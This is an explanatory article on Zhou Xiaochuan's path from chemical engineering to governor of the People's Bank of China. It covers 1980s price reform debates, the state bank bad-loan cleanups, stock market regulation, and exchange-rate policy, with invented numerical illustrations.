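# Zhou Xiaochuan: his career from chemical engineering to governor of the People's Bank of China

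## From chemical engineering to economic reform, 1972–1991

Zhou Xiaochuan (born January 1948) is a Chinese economist and former official who ran the People's Bank of China (PBOC), the country's central bank, from December 2002 to March 2018. He held the post longer than anyone else on the bank's list of *Former Governors*. The PBOC works under the State Council, China's cabinet, and is not independent of it. According to Caixin's profile *Zhou Xiaochuan*, the State Council or the Communist Party's top leadership made the fundamental decisions during his tenure. Zhou trained as an engineer, and before he held any financial post he worked on how to move a planned economy to market prices, a problem that occupied Chinese economists through the 1980s.

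The table draws on two biographies, the Boao Forum for Asia's *ZHOU Xiaochuan* (2017) and a conference biography from Tsinghua PBCSF (2024), a finance school at Tsinghua University. The entries for jobs before 1985 come from China Vitae, an online database of Chinese officials.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Graduates from the Beijing Institute of Chemical Technology |
| 1975–1985 | Technician, student, then engineer, Beijing Institute of Automation |
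| 1985 | Doctorate, Tsinghua University |
| 1986–1987 | Member, State Council leading group on the reform programme; deputy director of a research institute on economic reform |
| Nov 1986–Sept 1991 | Member, State Commission for Restructuring the Economic System |
| Dec 1986–Dec 1989 | Assistant minister of foreign trade |
| Sept 1991–Sept 1995 | Vice president, Bank of China (a state commercial bank) |
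| Oct 1995–Feb 1998 | Head, State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) |
| Oct 1996–Feb 1998 | Deputy governor, PBOC (alongside SAFE) |
| Feb 1998–Feb 2000 | President, China Construction Bank |
| Feb 2000–Dec 2002 | Chairman, China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) |
| Dec 2002–March 2018 | Governor, PBOC |
| Jan 2003–June 2018 | Chairman, PBOC Monetary Policy Committee |
| March 2013–March 2018 | Vice chairman, Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference |

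The biographies disagree on a few points. Tsinghua's lists Zhou as a deputy director of the reform research institute in 1986 and 1987, while China Vitae lists him as its director in 1986 only.

### An engineer's training

Zhou entered the chemical institute in 1972, when Chinese universities admitted workers, peasants and soldiers on recommendation instead of by examination. After graduating he spent three years as a technician at the automation institute, three as a student there and four as an engineer. The biographies all date his Tsinghua doctorate to 1985, at the end of this period. Tsinghua PBCSF gives the field as "system engineering in economics" and Caixin as "automation and system engineering", while the Boao Forum leaves it out. (Systems engineering is the design and control of complex systems by modelling how their parts interact.) None of the three biographies names a thesis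 or a supervisor, so it is hard to tell how much economics the degree contained. It probably contained some, since he was also doing research and policy analysis on economic reform from 1979 onwards, according to the Tsinghua biography.

Wu Jinglian, the economist who led the reform team that Zhou later joined, told Caixin that Zhou came to Western economics in the early 1980s and was greatly influenced by his father, who headed the machine-building ministry in that decade. "He learned his economics entirely from English-language books," Wu said. Wu was speaking some thirty years later, and "entirely" may be exaggerated. But his account fits the vocabulary Zhou used for the rest of his career, which came more from optimisation theory than from Marxist political economy.

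### Goals, constraints and shadow prices

Zhou gave his own account of that vocabulary in 2019, the year after he left the central bank, in *用数学规划思维看经济体系* ("Looking at the economic system through mathematical programming"). According to its abstract, the article is the general preface to his book *Mathematical Programming and Economic Analysis*. It is good evidence of how he later described China's reforms, but weaker evidence of how he reasoned in 1986.

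Mathematical programming means finding the best value of a goal, such as output, subject to limits on resources. Some limits are equations, such as the accounting identities behind GDP. Others are inequalities, such as the rule that an economy cannot use more labour or capital than it has. Zhou also counts foreign exchange as a productive resource, arguing that a developing country can use it to buy whatever else it lacks. Each limit has a shadow price, which is the gain in the goal from one more unit of the resource. If the best plan does not reach a limit, that limit is slack and its shadow price is zero.

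The following numbers are an invented illustration and do not come from Zhou. An economy makes two goods. A unit of the first is worth 3 and takes one unit of labour and two of foreign exchange, because it contains imported parts. A unit of the second is worth 2 and takes one unit of each. The country has 100 units of labour and 150 of foreign exchange. With x and y for the quantities of the two goods, neither of them negative, the problem is:

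- maximise 3x + 2y
- subject to x + y ≤ 100 (labour)
- and 2x + y ≤ 150 (foreign exchange)

The best plan is x = y = 50, which uses up both resources and yields 250. With one more unit of foreign exchange, the best plan is x = 51, y = 49, which yields 251, so the shadow price of foreign exchange is 1. With one more unit of labour instead, the best plan is x = 49, y = 52, which also yields 251, so the shadow price of labour is also 1. If foreign exchange rises to 250, the economy puts all its labour into the first good, making x = 100 and y = 0, which yields 300. This takes only 200 units of foreign exchange, so the other 50 are unused and the shadow price of foreign exchange falls to zero.

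In the original case, at prices of 1 and 1, a unit of the first good costs 1 + 2 = 3 to make and a unit of the second costs 1 + 1 = 2. Each good sells for exactly what it costs to make, and the resources are worth 100 + 150 = 250, the same as the output. Finding the best quantities and finding the right prices are therefore two forms of one problem, and mathematicians call each the dual of the other.

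If the government instead sells foreign exchange at an official price of 0.5 and lets wages move, a maker of the first good pays 1 for foreign exchange and has 2 left to spend on labour. A maker of the second pays 0.5 and has 1.5 left. The first group outbids the second for every worker, plans to make 100 units and applies for 200 units of foreign exchange. Only 150 exist, so an office has to ration them. If it gives all 150 to the makers of the first good, they produce 75 units worth 225, and 25 units of labour sit idle. To split the allotment correctly, the office would first have to solve the problem that the price was supposed to solve. Each licence also lets its holder buy for 0.5 foreign exchange that is worth 1 in the best plan, which gives people a reason to lobby or bribe for licences.

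Zhou carries the idea of duality well beyond linear models. Early reform, he writes, began from intuition, with contracts that let farm households keep what they produced beyond their obligations, and only later came to a theory of the best allocation of resources. In his view, allocation and incentive schemes such as the farm contracts are dual to each other, so a country that wants the best allocation has to get price-like incentives right. This duality is a theorem for linear programmes but closer to an analogy for farm contracts, where effort and information matter as much as prices. Zhou acknowledges some of the method's limits. If the set of feasible plans is not convex (if a straight line between two feasible plans can pass through infeasible ones), there may be no unique best plan and no procedure sure to find it, and improving a plan step by step may not lead to the best one.

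He also warns against relying on a single goal. A measurable goal makes it possible to calculate what a policy sacrifices, such as the output lost this year because of an environmental rule. But governments pursue several goals, and although market prices let statisticians combine coal and haircuts in GDP, nothing comparable lets them include social or moral aims. In a 2016 lecture at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), he described the central bank's own task as balancing several goals.

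Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the IMF, reviewed Zhou's book in *数学作为经济学思维方式的美* ("The beauty of mathematics as a way of thinking in economics"). The book's five parts cover economic models, national accounts, incentives, trading mechanisms and the problems of reform. Zhu mainly argues that Zhou treats mathematics as a framework for thought more than as a tool. He singles out a passage on crises like that of 2008, in which one failure triggers the next and nothing converges. Zhou proposes simulating such crises on many computers at once, each representing one kind of market behaviour. Zhu, who had managed to build only partial models of such spillovers at the IMF, thinks the idea is clever. However, he is a former colleague who admires Zhou, and he reports no results from such a simulation.

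### The 1986 package

In April 1986, Wu Jinglian became a deputy director of the Economic System Reform Program Design Office, a temporary body that the State Council had assigned to draft the major reforms of the next two years. According to Caixin's *Wu Jinglian and His Disciples Were The Key Brains Behind Reform* (2018), his researchers there included Zhou, Lou Jiwei (later finance minister) and Guo Shuqing (later a banking regulator). Their position became known as "coordinated reform".

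The package combined price reform with reform of taxes and public finance. In a 1987 article in the journal *科技导报* ("Science and Technology Review"), Wu explained why these reforms should be coordinated. Until then, he wrote, reform had mostly meant handing powers and profits down to enterprises and local governments. That had stimulated the economy but gave no guidance on where scarce resources should go. The government had issued dozens of rules giving enterprises more autonomy. But because prices were badly distorted, profits reflected luck as much as performance, and officials kept taking the new powers back to even out the differences. Public finance made this worse, because from 1980 local governments collected revenue from the enterprises under them. Each therefore built its own factories, protected them from competitors elsewhere and fought over materials. On this view, freeing prices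 alone would leave the local barriers in place, and reforming taxes alone would mean taxing profits that were still distorted by prices.

Wu wanted three things to advance together: independent enterprises, competitive markets, and a state that steered the economy through those markets. Critics said this required doing everything at once. He replied that the plan had always been to proceed in stages, taking measures in the right order and carrying out closely connected ones together. He answered the objection that one missed step would ruin the whole plan by saying that a design need not cover every detail as long as it captured the main connections, and that the government could correct it along the way.

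Zhou's documented part in this is small. The biographies show that he was a member of the State Council's leading group on the programme and held a senior post at the research institute, but they do not credit him with any particular draft. Caixin attributes the framework to the team under Wu. Wu himself wrote in 2005 that Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had supported the framework and rated it highly.

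The government nonetheless shelved it. In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), the economist Isabella Weber, who interviewed many of the participants, writes that Premier Zhao Ziyang had taken up the price reform himself but withdrew it in 1986 after economists who favoured gradual change persuaded him it was dangerous. Fear of unrest also discouraged the reform. *Move to Lift State Price Controls Stalls in China*, a Los Angeles Times report of March 1987, recalled that a first attempt to free some food prices had coincided with official urban inflation of 12% in 1985, and that price rises in Poland had led to riots in the 1970s and to the independent trade union Solidarity in 1980. In January 1987 a State Council circular again stressed stable prices.

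Wu's article contains another part of the explanation, though he does not present it as one. His plan for coordinated reform needed tight money, so that rising prices for scarce goods would not turn into general inflation, but by the autumn of 1986 the conditions it required had gone. Industrial growth had dropped from 24.8% in April 1985 to 0.9% in February 1986, and the authorities had responded by loosening credit. Wu expected the money supply to grow by about 22% in 1986. Debts between enterprises, which the new credit was meant to clear, rose from 16 billion yuan at the start of the year to 23 billion by the end of June.

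### Enterprises first, or two prices

Li Yining, an economist at Peking University, argued in *中国经济改革的理论与实践* ("The theory and practice of Chinese economic reform"), published in January 1989, that every camp wanted coordination and that the real dispute was over which reform should lead. The coordinated reformers in Wu's camp put prices first, but Li wanted ownership reform to lead, by turning state enterprises into joint-stock companies.

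Li's central argument was that prices guide only those who bear the consequences of their decisions. A state enterprise that does not bear its own losses need not respond to a higher price, and offices spending public money will buy at almost any price. Because materials were short everywhere, higher prices would not increase supply much either. Reformers often cited Guangdong province, where the shops had filled up once prices were freed. Li answered that the goods had come from neighbouring provinces that still controlled their prices, so the whole country could not do the same. Reformers also cited West Germany, which freed prices in 1948 and prospered, but Li replied that its firms were private. He added that the price of any product depends on the prices of land, plant and machinery, which no market can set until it is clear who owns them.

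Li still expected to free prices eventually. He planned to keep them broadly stable until 1990, adjust industrial prices in 1991–92 and move to market pricing in 1993–95, once the joint-stock form had spread. He had the benefit of hindsight, since Deng had called for rapid price reform in 1988 and then backed down amid the worst inflation since the 1940s. Li says, though, that he had predicted three years earlier that if reform failed, it would fail over prices.

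The other alternative, dual-track pricing, was already in operation. An enterprise delivered a quota to the state at the planned price and sold anything beyond it at the market price. A mine that had met its quota would earn the market price on the next tonne, so it had the right incentive to dig it, even though its quota coal still sold at the lower planned price. Weber regards this as a way of creating markets in which the state kept control of essential goods while planned producers learned to work for profit. She contrasts it with Russia, which lifted almost all price controls in January 1992 and went through prolonged inflation and a collapse in output.

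Wu replied that two systems side by side would aggravate each other's faults, widen the swings between boom and retrenchment, and leave open a return to the old order. He wanted the overlap to be short. Some later evidence supports him. Zhou Kaida and Chu Suxuan's 1991 article on combining planning with the market, *试论进一步改革计划经济与市场调节相结合的经济运行机制*, describes enterprises that dodged their quotas because the market paid more. The plan allotted Shanghai over 2,000 tonnes of silk a year, but the city received almost none in 1989. The argument from the margin works only if enterprises meet their quotas, and these did not. But the article also cites a survey of 24 provinces and cities in which compulsory planning covered only 16.2% of industrial output by 1988, which is roughly the withering away of the plan that the gradualists had hoped for.

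Any judgement of the 1986 package depends heavily on whether it was a "big bang". Weber treats "package reform" as close to the shock therapy later applied in Russia. She argues that privatisation and new institutions take years, so a government can carry out only the price liberalisation and austerity in such a package overnight. Wu's text describes stages and corrections, which differs from what Russia did in 1992. Weber notes that Vietnam freed its prices all at once in 1989 without hyperinflation or a deep recession, although she doubts that China could have done the same. In an interview with The China Project, *Reexamining Chinese economic reform from the 1980s to present*, she grants that the harm a big bang would have done in the 1980s is open to debate. The inflation of 1988 does not settle the question, because the tight monetary policy that Wu had asked for was not in place.

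Wu later explained China's success differently. In *我国经济体制改革的进程、问题和前景* ("The course, problems and prospects of China's economic reform") he argued that reform worked because China first let farms, village firms and foreign trade grow outside the state system, and that gradualness itself had little to do with it. By the early 1990s, enterprises outside state ownership produced about half of industrial output.

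Zhou himself spoke against the big bang in a September 2003 lecture in Hong Kong on reforming China's exchange rate. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's column on the lecture, *「帕累托最优化」理论* (2003), reports that he used convex sets to make the point and compared reform to climbing a mountain, where the straight line to the summit is the shortest route but runs through air or rock. By then he was a governor with a slow currency reform to defend, so the lecture cannot show what he thought in 1986, but it does make it hard to call him simply a shock therapist.

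### The trade ministry and a second project

After the package failed, Zhou stayed in government. In November 1986 he joined the State Commission for Restructuring the Economic System, and a month later he became an assistant minister of foreign trade. He also spent part of 1987 and 1988 as a visiting scholar at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He held the ministry post until December 1989 and his seat on the commission until September 1991, when he moved to the Bank of China. Those years included the inflation of 1988 and the halt to reform after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. The biographies list his two government posts but don't link him to any specific decision in either.

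Deng reopened the subject early in 1992 by touring southern China in support of the reformers. In April, Wu proposed that the Party make a "socialist market economy" its aim, and the Party congress adopted the phrase that autumn. Zhou later wrote that its main economic explanation was the best allocation of resources.

The researchers of 1986 gathered again under Wu for a project that ran from 1992 to 1994. According to Caixin, they proposed a central bank with more control over the money supply and commercial lenders, a path to a fully convertible yuan, a value-added tax to replace other levies, a payroll tax, a new division of revenue between the centre and the provinces, and the conversion of state enterprises into companies. They also made proposals on housing and social security. Caixin credits the group as a whole and does not say who wrote each proposal. Many of the proposals went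 into the reform document that a Party plenum endorsed in November 1993, when Zhou was a vice president of the Bank of China.

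## Repairing the state banks and regulating the stock market

Zhou was a vice president of the state-owned Bank of China in the early 1990s. In *Improve legal system and financial ecology* (2004), a speech to Chinese economists, he recalled that the bank had plenty of written rules, but people at head office knew that practice usually differed from them. Branches considered the wishes of head office, the local government and the local office of the central bank, which supervised them. In his view, head office wrote rules largely to avoid blame for mistakes. He dealt with the consequences of lending under these conditions in his later posts at China Construction Bank, the CSRC and the PBOC.

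### Why the loans went bad

Before designing the rescue of 2003, Chinese officials surveyed the causes of the state banks' non-performing loans, which are loans whose borrowers have stopped paying as agreed. Zhou gave the results in his 2004 speech.

| Cause | Share of bad loans |
|---|---|
| State planning and administrative intervention | 30% |
| Defaults by state enterprises on loans made under state policy | 30% |
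| Closures, mergers and conversions of enterprises on state orders | 10% |
| Interference by local governments, including weak protection of creditors in court | 10% |
| The banks' own poor management | 20% |

By this count the state caused four-fifths of the problem. Officials who wanted the state to pay for a rescue had a reason to reach that answer, and Zhou had run one of the banks, so the last figure may be too low. But the pattern fits the price problem he had worked on in the 1980s. In his 2016 IMF lecture, he said the losses from distorted prices and misused resources had usually ended up in the banks. For example, a factory that lost money because the state held down the price of its product could survive on bank loans it could not repay.

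Nobody knew exactly how large the banks' bad loans were, since China did not yet have proper standards for classifying loans. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Zhou, cites estimates that bad loans exceeded 25% of all lending in 1996. Many foreign observers called the big banks "technically insolvent", meaning they owed more than their assets were worth.

Even so, the banks did not run out of cash, which an article in China Daily (2004) attributed to government control of the industry, especially of deposit rates. Because other banks could not offer a better rate, savers left their deposits where they were, and a bank could be insolvent for years and still meet withdrawals.

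### The clean-up of 1998–99

As a first step, the government issued 270 billion yuan (about $33 billion) of special treasury bonds in 1998 and put the same amount into the four largest state banks. According to Central Banking's profile, the money was in place by the end of 1997, but Zhou, who took over Construction Bank in February 1998, dates the bonds to 1998.

In 1999 the government set up four state-owned asset management companies to take over bad loans and recover what they could within ten years. Each worked with one bank. Cinda, the first, was formed out of Construction Bank while Zhou was the bank's president, though it is unclear how much of the design was his. The companies took over about 1.4 trillion yuan of loans. Zhou puts the figure at 1 trillion, and he may have counted differently, since the companies exchanged some of the debt for shares in the borrowers.

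Companies of this kind usually buy bad loans at a steep discount, as the research group MacroPolo (2018) notes, but China's paid face value, according to Peresa and Vidon of the Banque de France. The effect can be shown with a hypothetical bank that has loans of 100, deposits of 96 and capital of 4, the amount its owners would have left after paying everyone else. Of the loans, 25 are bad and will bring in only 5.

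| | Assets | Deposits | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the bank reports them | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| With the bad loans at their true value | 80 | 96 | −16 |
| After the bank sells the bad loans for 25 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| After the owner adds 4 in cash | 104 | 96 | 8 |

The sale restores the stated 4 of capital, but the buyer has paid 25 for loans worth 5 and so bears the loss of 20. If the buyer had paid only 5, the bank's capital would have stayed at −16, and the owner would have had to add 24 to bring it to 8. Where the state owns both the bank and the buyer, it pays 24 either way. Selling at face value only moves most of the loss somewhere less visible. (In China the new capital came a year before the sale, but the arithmetic is the same.)

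According to Central Banking, the companies paid with their own bonds. They could not expect to repay these from what they collected, so the banks' recovery depended on the state backing the companies. *China's asset management corporations*, a 2002 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, described the financing as "less than transparent" and judged that the PBOC had so far taken on more of the risk than the finance ministry. It also found that the companies had taken over less than half of the four banks' bad loans in their first two years. If they took 1.4 trillion yuan, the original total was more than 2.8 trillion.

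The companies recovered little. Zhou recalled that experts from the World Bank and Eastern Europe had privately expected them to recover 40–45% if China improved its laws and courts. By late 2004 the rate was below 20%, and he expected it to fall further because the better assets had gone first. He accepted that the companies' weak incentives and bureaucratic habits were partly to blame, but he blamed the law more. When the government had a state enterprise declared bankrupt as a matter of policy, workers' claims came before those of the banks, even on land that the enterprise had pledged as collateral. In such cases, banks recovered less than 1.2% of their loans on average. One bank had done better by selling its bad loans to a local government, which recovered 30%. Zhou was uneasy about this too, because the higher recovery was probably due to local officials' influence over the courts.

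None of this would help for long if the banks kept lending as before. At Construction Bank, Zhou moved quickly into mortgages for private customers, who could offer collateral. Barry Naughton's *Economic Policy after the 16th Party Congress* (2003) describes this as part of the bank's long struggle to become solvent.

### A referee for the stock market

The stock market gave state enterprises another source of money, which they did not have to repay. Heilmann (2001), in *Der chinesische Aktienmarkt* ("The Chinese stock market"), argued that China's leaders had used regulation to support these enterprises and make the market grow quickly, putting these goals ahead of consistent standards. Zhou described the regulator's job differently when he became chairman of the CSRC in 2000. Caixin quotes him as saying, "Regulatory agencies can only act as referees, not athletes or coaches."

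Besides enforcing market rules, the CSRC then ran the quota that determined which companies could list. Naughton explains in *The Politics of the Stock Market* (2002) how this led to corruption. A state enterprise kept the money from its share offering, so it would pay a lot for permission to list. Securities firms made their living by getting the commission to approve their clients. They and other insiders bought new shares at a low initial price and resold them at a higher one, which lasted as long as the government kept shares scarce. In April 2001 the CSRC abolished the quota and opened listing to any company that met a set of conditions.

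The commission also declared 2001 its "year of supervision". It hired inspectors, required companies to publish accounts more often, began delisting failing companies and ordered that independent directors make up a third of each board. By October it had punished 9% of listed companies for faulty disclosure, up from almost none. In its best-known manipulation case, a network of shell companies had used 627 bogus accounts to buy 85% of the circulating shares in Yi'an Keji, a poultry-feed maker with some undeveloped high-tech plans. The shell companies traded the shares among themselves until the price passed 100 yuan. The CSRC fined them and the people behind them 898 million yuan, including damages.

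How far this changed the market is disputed. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Equity Markets* (2002) reports that observers thought the CSRC became less strict when share prices fell, and that in March 2002 it issued a much weaker version of accounting rules it had announced in December. Fraud was a serious problem. One listed company, Guangxia (Yinchuan), had invented almost 95% of the earnings it reported for 1999 and 2000. Zhou had recruited heavily from abroad, and staff who had made their careers in China resented the newcomers. His legal deputy, Gao Xiqing, left soon after Zhou did. Naughton credits Zhou with real achievements but calls his agenda "unfinished, at best".

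### The sale of state shares

The CSRC also took much of the blame for a policy it had not designed. By 1998 China's pension system was paying out more than it took in, and some provinces were using younger workers' savings to pay current pensioners. Meanwhile, only 35% of the shares in listed companies could be publicly traded at the end of 2001, and state bodies held nearly all the rest.

On 12 June 2001, the State Council issued a rule to fund pensions by selling some of these shares. According to a summary by the law firm Han Kun, whenever a company with state shareholders offered shares to the public, those shareholders had to sell shares worth 10% of the capital raised and give the proceeds to the national social security fund. An offering of 1 billion yuan would bring another 100 million yuan of state shares to the market, in principle at the market price.

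*Selling Down the State Share* (Naughton, 2002) traces the decision to Premier Zhu Rongji. Zhu had received a proposal to transfer 2 trillion yuan of shares straight into the pension fund, but he preferred the labour ministry's plan to raise only 10–20 billion yuan a year. The finance ministry worked out the terms, and the CSRC had to implement them.

Few state shares ever reached the market, but prices fell as soon as rumours of the plan spread, because what people will pay for a share depends on the price they expect to get for it later. Putting all the non-circulating shares on the market would have nearly tripled the supply, and the rule suggested that the government meant to move in that direction. Many investors had also assumed that the government would keep prices up because it held so many shares, which seemed less likely once it was selling. The Shanghai index dropped from over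 2,200 in June to about 1,600 in October, and the circulating shares lost 400 billion yuan in value, at least twenty times what the plan was meant to raise in a year. The plan may not account for the whole fall, since shares had been expensive to begin with and a crackdown on fraud was also under way.

On 22 October Zhu stopped the sales, and the CSRC announced the suspension that night. A Hong Kong newspaper reported that more than twenty securities firms had secretly agreed to dump shares to make him stop the sales, though Naughton could not confirm the details. The State Council formally ended the sales eight months later (Guo and Zhang 2002, *"Complete Circulation" Should not be Abandoned*). Guo (2002), writing for the State Council's own research centre, raised another objection, that the rule took the proceeds from companies that local governments had financed and gave the money to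 the central government.

The CSRC asked the public for better ideas and received more than 4,100. A January 2002 draft would have let existing shareholders buy state shares below the market price, to offset losses on the shares they already held. But the market fell again, and Zhou had to promise that sales would resume only when the market was stable and investors had protection.

The 2005 reform took up the idea of compensation. Its purpose was to make the non-circulating shares tradable, not to raise money for pensions. Each company negotiated its own terms, and the holders of non-circulating shares compensated the other shareholders, usually with free shares, after those shareholders had voted on the offer. Suppose an investor holds 10 shares at 10 yuan and the price will fall to 8 once all shares can trade. A gift of 2.5 shares leaves the investor with 12.5 shares at 8 yuan, still worth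 100. Shang Fulin had succeeded Zhou at the CSRC by then, but Central Banking credits the PBOC under Zhou with promoting the reform. The State Council later moved closer to the plan for funding pensions that Zhu had turned down. In 2017 it replaced the rules on state-share sales with direct transfers of state capital to the social security fund, according to Han Kun's *国有资本划转新规“49 号文”解读* ("Reading the new rules on transfers of state capital").

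### Foreign reserves for two banks

At the end of 2002, when Zhou became governor, bad loans still made up 15.3% of lending at Construction Bank, 23.7% at the Bank of China, 25.8% at the Industrial and Commercial Bank and 36.6% at the Agricultural Bank, according to Naughton's *Financial Reconstruction* (2004). In March 2004 Wen Jiabao, Zhu's successor as premier, put the total at nearly 2 trillion yuan, according to CCTV's *Chinese state commercial banks face last-ditch battle* (2004).

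Smaller countries leaving central planning had often sold their failing banks to foreigners. In his IMF lecture, Zhou said that China could not do this because its banking system was so large and had so many tiers that it was hard to find foreign investors able and willing to buy it. He argued that the government could not pay for repairs from its budget either, since its revenue had at one point fallen to about 10% of GDP and the planned economy had left other bills. So the central bank had to act, and it had its own reason to, because monetary policy depends on working banks. The argument about size is strong, but it rules out only a quick sale to foreigners, not a gradual sale to private Chinese owners. The argument about revenue is weaker for 2003, because revenue hit its low point in the 1990s.

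China did have foreign exchange, and in October 2003, Naughton writes, the State Council decided to use some of the reserves for the banks. Central Huijin, a new state company, was registered on 16 December with capital of 372 billion yuan, or $45 billion. It put half into the Bank of China and half into Construction Bank, in time for their year-end accounts. (Central Banking dates the injection to January 2004.) The banks were to keep the money in foreign currency so that it would not affect the exchange rate.

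The government called this an investment and said that the banks would not use it to write off bad loans. Instead they set aside their existing capital, a little over 300 billion yuan, for that purpose. Naughton points out that money is fungible, so this was still a bailout. But using the existing capital for write-offs wiped out the finance ministry's stake and made Huijin the owner. The banks also sold bad loans differently from how they had in 1999. According to Zhou, the two banks sold 300 billion yuan of loans to Cinda at market price, so they had to recognise the loss themselves. Central Banking puts the transfers in this round at 1.2 trillion yuan and says that the asset management companies bid for the loans at auction.

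Before receiving new capital, a bank had to improve its management and write off loans from its own resources. It could then become a joint-stock company, sell a stake to a foreign partner and finally list on a stock exchange. Zhou said in January 2004 that the next stage would concentrate on internal reform and corporate governance, according to Xinhua's *China speeds up reform on state-owned commercial banks* (2004). When Construction Bank was incorporated that September, he said that changing how it operated mattered more than becoming a company, which was "not the ultimate goal", according to the bank's text of his speech. Guo Shuqing, Zhou's colleague from the 1986 reform team and the first head of Huijin, later became the bank's chairman, cut the number of directors by three-quarters and introduced performance-related pay. Construction Bank listed in Hong Kong in October 2005 and the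 Bank of China in June 2006, both later than planned.

In the same speech, Zhou said the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had made the decision to reform the banks. Naughton considers him the leading technocrat behind the programme, but says it is unclear whether he wrote the detailed plan. Wen accepted the blueprint and built political support for it.

### Losses and control

Critics said the two banks had not earned the money. Both reported a sharp fall in their bad-loan ratios in 2003, but mainly because they had lent much more; the amount of bad loans had hardly changed. Others thought it unfair to help the two strongest banks first, especially as Zhou and the new banking regulator, Liu Mingkang, had each run one of them. It was also unclear whether the law allowed the government to use reserves in this way.

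A broader complaint is that the state carried the losses and kept control. It did carry the losses, and Peresa and Vidon cite a contemporary estimate of close to 30% of GDP for the whole clean-up. But the losses already existed, and if the state had not covered them, much of the burden would have fallen on depositors. The complaint about control is harder to answer. Zhou's own survey found that state direction had caused most of the bad loans, and the plan left the state as majority shareholder. Naughton saw some protection in foreign partners, outside shareholders and the promise of no more bailouts. Lou Jiwei, another member of the 1986 team and by then vice minister of finance, said, "This is the last time!" Before the end of 2004, however, Zhou was saying that the Industrial and Commercial Bank and the Agricultural Bank would need similar treatment. He compared such rescues to trimming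 a cat's tail, which is better done in one cut, and noted that Hungary had needed three.

By June 2006 bad loans had fallen to 9.47% of lending at the state commercial banks, according to Huang's *Non-Performing Loan of China's Banking System*, though this left out about 396 billion yuan still held by the asset management companies. It is harder to show that the banks were lending better. GlobalCapital's *Zhou dismisses loan warnings* cites an IMF analysis suggesting that the four big banks still failed to assess risk properly. Zhou replied that a small share of new bad loans was normal in an immature credit market, as long as the banks had set aside enough to cover them.

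The central bank lost its hold on the banks in 2007, when the government created a sovereign wealth fund, the China Investment Corporation, and merged Huijin into it. The fund answered to the State Council and drew its staff from the finance ministry and the planning commission, so the finance ministry, which had lost its stake in 2003, regained some influence. Central Banking counts this among the PBOC's setbacks but also quotes an unnamed China expert who says Zhou supported the fund's creation.

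## The yuan, interest rates and a central bank without independence

As governor, Zhou could propose interest rates and exchange rates, but he needed approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, to set them. Article 5 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on the People's Bank of China*, which dates from 1995 and took its present form in 2003, requires this approval for the annual money supply, interest rates, exchange rates and any other matters the State Council specifies. On the rest of monetary policy, the bank may act first and report afterwards. Article 7 lets the bank carry out policy "independently" of local governments and other departments, but only under the State Council's leadership.

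A persuasive governor could still influence policy. Soon after Zhou took over, he became alarmed at how fast banks were lending, especially for property, and the PBOC began to restrain them despite objections from powerful rivals in the bureaucracy. According to Central Banking, Premier Wen Jiabao came to agree with the bank and approved a rise in interest rates in 2004. The Party leadership stands above the State Council, though the 2003 law does not mention it. Lawmakers began reviewing a revision of the law in June 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the draft would commit the PBOC to upholding the Party centre's unified leadership of financial work.

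### One score for several goals

The law gives monetary policy one objective, to keep the currency stable and thereby promote growth. But in his June 2016 IMF lecture, Zhou said the government set the bank four goals each year: stable prices, growth, employment and a rough balance in China's payments with other countries. He added two longer-term goals, financial reform and the development of financial markets. To choose among them, he described a method from mathematical programming in which the bank would give each goal a weight, add the results into one score and pick the policy with the highest score.

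A made-up example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose loose policy brings growth of 9% and inflation of 5%, while tight policy brings 7% and 2%. The score is growth minus w times inflation. If w is 0.5, loose policy scores 6.5 and tight policy scores 6. If w is 1, loose policy scores 4 and tight policy scores 5. Tight policy scores higher whenever w is above 2/3, so the choice of weight largely determines the choice of policy.

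Zhou's solution was to imitate a market. He thought the bank could consult decision-makers and experts to find "fair values" for its goals, comparable to the prices used in GDP. These values would serve as weights that changed with events, with financial stability counting for more in a crisis and price stability for more when inflation was high. The analogy is weak because buyers in a market give up something of their own and a panel of experts does not. Shifting weights also make the bank hard to check, since almost any decision is best under some set of weights.

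He acknowledged that this arrangement reduced the bank's independence. A central bank with one goal can be left alone fairly easily, but one with several needs other agencies' cooperation, and financial regulation draws it into politics. He thought the bank's closeness to the government had been worthwhile because it let the PBOC push reforms through. A bank focused only on inflation might have blocked the lifting of price controls, because lifting them raises prices. He expected the bank to have fewer goals once the transition to a market economy was complete. His argument defends the PBOC of the 1990s better than that of 2016, when the bank itself managed two of the most important prices still under official control, the exchange rate and the interest rate.

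### Holding the yuan at 8.28

Zhou was head of SAFE and a deputy governor of the PBOC when the currencies of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and other neighbours collapsed in 1997–98. Their exports became cheaper than China's, and Chinese officials debated whether to devalue the yuan. Zhou and the then governor, Dai Xianglong, argued that not devaluing would support confidence, help China's bid to join the World Trade Organization and protect the Hong Kong dollar. In February 1998 Zhou reportedly assured SAFE's regional heads that the yuan would hold its value. Zhu Rongji announced the decision not to devalue in March, the month he became premier.

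Joseph Yam, who then ran the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, told Central Banking that the decision was pivotal in stabilising the crisis. But China went through slower growth and a long deflation between 1998 and 2002, and keeping its exchange rate fixed while its neighbours' currencies were cheaper probably made both worse.

After China joined the WTO in 2001, the yuan came under pressure to rise instead. Exporters and foreign investors brought in more dollars than anyone wanted to buy at 8.28 yuan, so the PBOC had to buy the rest. When it buys 1 billion dollars from a commercial bank, it pays by adding 8.28 billion yuan to that bank's account at the PBOC. This is new money, and if the bank lends it on, it spreads through the economy and pushes up prices.

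Sterilisation means taking the new money back. The PBOC can sell the bank 8.28 billion yuan of its own bills, which are short-term, interest-bearing debts, or it can raise the share of deposits that banks must keep in reserve. If the banks together hold 1,656 billion yuan of deposits, raising that share by half a percentage point adds the same 8.28 billion to their required reserves.

The PBOC held dollars and owed yuan, so a stronger yuan would cause it a loss. If the rate moved from 8.28 to 8.11 yuan to the dollar, every 1 billion dollars it held would be worth 0.17 billion yuan less, but its debts would not change. The longer China put off a stronger yuan, the more dollars the bank held and the more the eventual rise would cost it.

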